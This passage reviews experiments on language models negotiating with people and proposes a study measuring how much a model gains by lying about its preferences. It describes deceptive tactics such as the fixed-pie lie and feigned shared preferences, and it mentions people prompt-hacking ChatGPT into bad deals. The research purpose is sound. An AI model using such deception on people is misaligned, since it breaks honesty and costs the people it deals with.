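Most of the experiments that recorded false claims by language models had models bargain with each other, so they can't show whether a person would believe a model's claim, accept a worse deal because of it or walk away. Other experiments had people bargain with language models, but mostly to find out who does better or how people treat a machine. None of the experiments with people compared honest and lying versions of the same model.

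### The Human-Agent League without IAGO

The Human-Agent League returned in August 2025 as a pilot at an AI conference in Montreal. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports 1,452 negotiations by 27 people, who exchanged offers with an automated agent for up to five minutes at a time. About 45% of these negotiations ended in a deal, from 40% in a grocery scenario to 49% in a simple trade. In the first IAGO experiment on the fixed-pie lie, 97% of negotiations ended in a deal.

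The scoring probably explains much of the difference. People competed for a share of $1,000, and for anyone who had played a scenario type more than four times, ANAC counted only the three best results, so someone who planned to play again lost nothing by rejecting a mediocre deal. The two winners played 177 and 203 negotiations, and the five busiest players accounted for more than half of all negotiations. In the pilot, the two sides exchanged only offers, so there were no false statements to record. ANAC doesn't identify the agents as language models.

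Agents in the 2026 league could also send free text, but they didn't have to be language models. Designers could program their own strategy or assemble one from ready-made parts. ANAC planned an optional first round against language models that imitated people with different personalities, then rounds against people recruited online.

According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), 19 agents qualified for the official competition. On 20 August, the organisers announced winners for points and for people's ratings of the agents. With both prizes, a designer can see whether an agent lost goodwill in earning its points, but neither prize depends on whether the agent told the truth. The human players' prizes were again based on their best sessions, so they too could risk walking away.

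The league's ranking also can't show how much agents gain by lying, because the entrants differ too much in skill. In a tournament of 576 negotiations during the season, the top agent scored 5,948 and the league's default agent scored 2,500.

### What people offer a machine

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested whether people treat a language model as they would treat another person. Participants in a laboratory divided 100 points with either another participant or a GPT-based agent. The first player made an offer, the second could counter, and the first could then make a final offer. Each rejection cut the value of the points to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second. After ten rounds, the experimenters picked one at random and paid participants 40 yen for each point they had earned in it, plus a fixed 500 yen.

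If both players cared only about their own points, the second would accept just 16 of the 100 points. In the last stage, the first player could demand everything, which by then would be worth 36 points to them. To avoid that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage and keep 40, which by then would be worth 16 to them, so an immediate offer of 16 is just as good.

People offered more to another person than to the AI, but they were about as willing to accept an unfair division from the AI as from a person. They were more willing to accept an unfair division from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant. This may matter in practice because a company's chatbot also bargains on someone else's behalf. Both players wanted the same points, so the agent had no priorities to misstate.

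*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found a similar gap in offers. Human proposers who had one opponent labelled human and another labelled AI offered an average of 3.33 points to the first and 2.39 to the second. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds.

These results could matter for the fixed-pie lie, which makes an unequal division look equal. If people think an AI deserves less than half, a deal that looks equal may not satisfy them. The evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily people accepted unfair offers from a person and from an AI, but they cite an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person.

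Language models' lower offers did not always put them at a disadvantage. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people played retailers and negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. But the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, with no persuasive messages.

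### GPT-5 against business students

The most detailed results come from *PieArena*, in which business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one task, a student sold a property to the model, negotiating only the price. The buyer's highest acceptable price was $200,000 above the seller's lowest, and each side's gain was its share of that difference.

Of 89 negotiations, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis covers 68 of the deals, chosen to balance who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the additional planning steps:

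| Version of GPT-5 | GPT-5's average gain | Student's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $116,279 | $83,721 |
| With planning | $124,824 | $75,176 |

GPT-5 took 60% of the gains on average. It did significantly better than the students in both versions, but the difference between the versions wasn't significant (p = 0.21).

GPT-5 was always the buyer, so this doesn't establish that it was the better negotiator. Some bargaining tasks favour one side, and *PieArena* accounts for this when it ranks models against each other. But it reports no negotiations between two students over this property, which would show how much a human buyer usually gets.

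In the other task, 55 students negotiated a seven-issue job offer with the planning version of GPT-5, and 51 reached a deal. The model and the students alternated between the roles of recruiter and candidate across the sessions. In a balanced set of 40 deals, the students took 54% of the gains and the model 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the students' share 44.5% to 62.9%). The students had just received coaching on negotiations of this kind, so it is hard to say why GPT-5 did worse here than in the property sale.

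The incentives may have affected both results. Students received course credit and individual feedback, and had to write about their performance. There was also a $200 lottery prize for completing a deal, regardless of its terms. *PieArena* cites a review of earlier experiments in which the size of financial incentives made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. Even so, a reward for any deal gives people a reason to accept a poor one, and the students may have walked away less often than they would have with their own money at stake.

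*PieArena* reports how often models made false claims in negotiations with each other, but not in these negotiations with students. Lying may explain little of GPT-5's lead over the students. If GPT-5 lied to them as often as it did to other models, the students never lied, and the relationship between lies and gains was the same as in the contests between models, its lies would account for about 1 of the 10 points by which it beat an even split. This estimate is rough because students may be easier or harder to fool than models.

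### A chatbot told to compete

*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it varied how hard the model bargained, not whether it told the truth. It reports two laboratory experiments with business undergraduates and one online experiment with professional negotiators. Participants played suppliers and negotiated with a buyer built on ChatGPT, which was prompted to compete with some of them and to collaborate with others.

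The competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. People trusted it less, were less satisfied with the outcome and had less desire to deal with it again. They also adopted more of its style, using more insistent and intimidating language. Similarly, in the IAGO experiment, people became more willing to authorise deception after meeting a tough agent, although using intimidating language is different from being willing to deceive.

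Herold and colleagues compared negotiating approaches without separating honest messages from dishonest ones, so the chatbot told to compete may have won better terms by bluffing about its budget or rival suppliers, or just by persisting. People's dislike of this chatbot doesn't show that they detected lies, because people in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* also distrusted a truthful agent that demanded a lot.

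Less is known about which parts of a model's manner matter to people. Herold's competitive chatbot, for example, could have been more dominant, less warm or both. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, leave open whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI as they would from a person. The large-scale evidence so far comes from negotiations between AI agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write prompts for language-model negotiators and ran more than 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents did well on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

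### Early models that people could talk round

Earlier experiments showed that people could easily exploit a language model. In *Negotiating with LLMS*, Schneider, Haag and Kruse (2023) had more than 40 people haggle over prices with ChatGPT. The prices people obtained varied widely. Some got the model to accept deals it should have refused by prompt hacking, which means writing messages that lead a model to act against its instructions. This doesn't work on a scripted agent on IAGO, because no argument can change its rule for accepting offers.

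Other early experiments are less useful for measuring what a model can gain because they had other purposes. In *ACE* (2024), 100 people each received a flat $8 to haggle twice with a chatbot over a used car, to test whether coaching improved people's bargaining. In *GLEE* (2024), people traded offers through a web page. In one game they sold a product worth $8,000, but the average bonus was 15 cents, so a bad price cost players almost nothing in real money.

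Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, paid people much better. Their 216 participants received $4 plus the value they had gained from trading coloured chips in one of two games. But people traded only with people, and language models played the same games only with each other, so the study doesn't show how a person would respond to a model. According to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary, the two groups gained about the same amount in total, but the models made cautious proposals that other models usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

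### Scripted liars and language models compared

These experiments can be compared with those that used scripted agents, although few of them measured the same things. An empty cell in the table means there is no figure for that agent. The last two rows come from negotiations between models because the experiments with people provide no measure of the gain from deception and no ratings of how fair people thought a language model's deals were.

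| Agent and opponent | Gain over the same agent without the deception | Agent's share | Ended in a deal | Fairness or satisfaction | Willingness to deal again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent against people, 2017 | | About 70%, according to the organisers | | | Lower than for honest Pinocchio, in a combined likeability score |
| Scripted liar that wanted 60%, against people | | At least 60% | 97%, including other versions | About as satisfied as with agents that wanted 50% | |
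| Scripted liars that wanted 69% or 76%, against people | | At least 69% | 84%, including honest versions | No detectable difference from honest versions | |
| GPT-5 buying property from students (*PieArena*) | | 60% | 92% | | |
| GPT-5 negotiating a job with students (*PieArena*) | | 46% | 93% | | |
| Competitive ChatGPT buyer against people (Herold and colleagues) | | | | Less satisfied than with the collaborative version | Lower than for the collaborative version |
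| Language model acting desperate, against GPT-4 | About 20% | | | | |
| Claude against Claude, rated by the people it represented | | | | About 4 out of 7, where 4 is fair to both sides | |

The 20% figure comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which compared a model's results with and without acting desperate. Acting desperate is different from stating false preference weights, and the opponent was another language model, which may be easier to persuade than a person. LyingAgent gained about 40% in the league, but over a different and weaker honest agent, so its cell in that column is empty.

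The shares aren't quite comparable either. *PieArena* counts only what each side gained over walking away, while the IAGO studies counted all the points. A 32–20 deal on IAGO gives the agent 62% of the points but 64% of the gains, because each side would have received 4 points without a deal. The difference would be larger if the payoffs for walking away were higher.

GPT-5 took about the same share in the property sale as the scripted liar that held out for 60%. Nobody had told GPT-5 to lie, and an honest version of the scripted agent also held out for 60%. An agent's share of a deal therefore doesn't show whether the agent lied or how much it gained by lying.

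### Why a higher score doesn't show that lying worked

A scripted agent tells the same kind of lie every time, and its designer has worked out in advance how to benefit from it. A language model can write anything, so it may lie about its budget in one message and reveal its real limit in the next. *LLM Rationalis?* found that questioning and listening techniques made up about 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of the models'. A model that doesn't find out what the other side wants can't use the fixed-pie lie well.

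In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a Claude agent looking for a bicycle said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent, also Claude, asked for $75, and they settled on $65. Revealing the budget apparently did not hurt the buyer, but a more aggressive seller could have started at $100.

*Project Deal* was a marketplace that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them with the other employees' agents. No person took part in the bargaining. In the version of the market where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

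Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which a stronger model, Opus 4.5, represented some people and a weaker one, Haiku 4.5, represented others. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku). Among 28 people who had each model represent them once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

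Anthropic attributes the difference in prices to the quality of the models and doesn't suggest that Opus lied more. So people can lose money to a more skilful agent and still think the deal fair, much as they did with the scripted liars. The finding is limited because the people were judging deals their own agents had made, not bargaining themselves. Still, a high score and a satisfied opponent aren't enough to show that an agent lied successfully.

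Telling the agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices in *Project Deal*, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Herold and colleagues found that competitive prompting helped against people. The contrast suggests that researchers can't assume a tactic that works on models will also work on people, or the reverse. It doesn't prove that people give in more easily than models do, because the tasks and prompts differed.

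### One model, honest and lying

An experiment could measure what a language model gains by lying if people played the four-item task against the same model under different instructions. An open version would tell people its true ranking of the items. A silent version would decline to reveal its preferences but say nothing false. A lying version would ask what the person wanted, then claim to want the same. As in a clean test of a scripted agent, everything else would stay the same, and every version would introduce itself as AI. People might still offer less to an AI than to a person, but this would apply to all three versions.

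The experiment needs the silent version because an agent that learns people's ranking can propose the 41–26 division without lying. With only the open version for comparison, the measured gain from lying might include points that the agent could have gained by keeping quiet. The gain would instead be the liar's average score minus the average score of the better-scoring honest version.

Keeping the opening offer constant matters because Cosentino and colleagues found that language models' first offers largely determined their final deals. They also found that models playing sellers were more accommodating than models playing buyers. The four-item task has no buyer or seller, so it avoids that difference.

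Vaccaro and Curhan argue that AI agents suit experiments like this because a researcher can change one trait and keep the others steady, which people find hard to do. But honesty may be difficult to change on its own. A model that falsely says "I like spices best too" may seem friendlier than one that states its own preference, and people might give it more points because they like it. Independent raters could read the conversations, without knowing which version wrote them, and score how warm and forceful the agent was. If the lying version seemed warmer, the experimenters could have the open and silent versions agree with the person about something irrelevant to the deal.

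The experimenters couldn't rely on instructions alone to stop the honest versions from lying, since telling agents never to lie did little in *Trilemma*. They could have a program compare every statement about preferences with the agent's point values, and ask the model to rewrite any message that broke its version's rules. If a false statement still got through, they should keep that negotiation in the results for its assigned version, because dropping it could remove the most difficult conversations from only one group.

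The model must also be able to use what it learns to get better deals, which Cosentino's models often failed to do. One remedy is to have a program calculate the offers and let the model write only the messages. This would also keep people from talking the model into bad deals. But it would make the agent more like LyingAgent with better conversation, so a second experiment should let the model choose its own offers.

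The experimenters could adapt the payment scheme from *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). Its participants negotiated with each other online for $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good their final agreement was. In the four-item task, a bonus of 10 cents per point would give people $3.50 for an honest 35–35 deal, $2.60 for the liar's 41–26 deal and 40 cents for no deal. Someone who believed the lie would lose 90 cents, which the experimenters could repay afterwards when they explained the deception.

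Besides recording both sides' points, researchers could ask people how fair the deal was and which items they thought the agent wanted most. This would measure people's beliefs more directly than having a language model estimate them, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. To measure willingness to deal again, researchers could offer each person a second paid negotiation with either the same agent or an unfamiliar one. That choice would be more informative than a rating because money would be at stake.

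Breakdowns could easily cancel the gain from lying. Suppose that 92% of people reached a deal with the open version, as they did with GPT-5 in the property sale, and that each deal gave both sides 35 points. The open version would average 32.5 points, counting the breakdowns. If the lying version got 41 points from every deal, it would average more only if at least 77% of people agreed to one.

Failed negotiations also make scores more variable, so the experiment would need more people than a comparison of completed deals alone. If the scores in completed deals had a standard deviation of 5 points and 8% of negotiations failed in each version, detecting a 3-point gain with 80% probability would take about 190 people per version, or 570 in all. Paying them at the suggested rates would cost around $3,500, before any compensation for the deceived participants.

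Replacing most of the people with language models would be cheaper, and Vaccaro and Curhan describe statistical methods for combining many simulated negotiations with fewer real ones. Simulations could help the experimenters choose opening offers and find faults in the instructions. They would be less reliable for predicting how many people would walk away. The toughest of the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 almost always reached a deal with a model that imitated people, but often failed to reach one with actual people.
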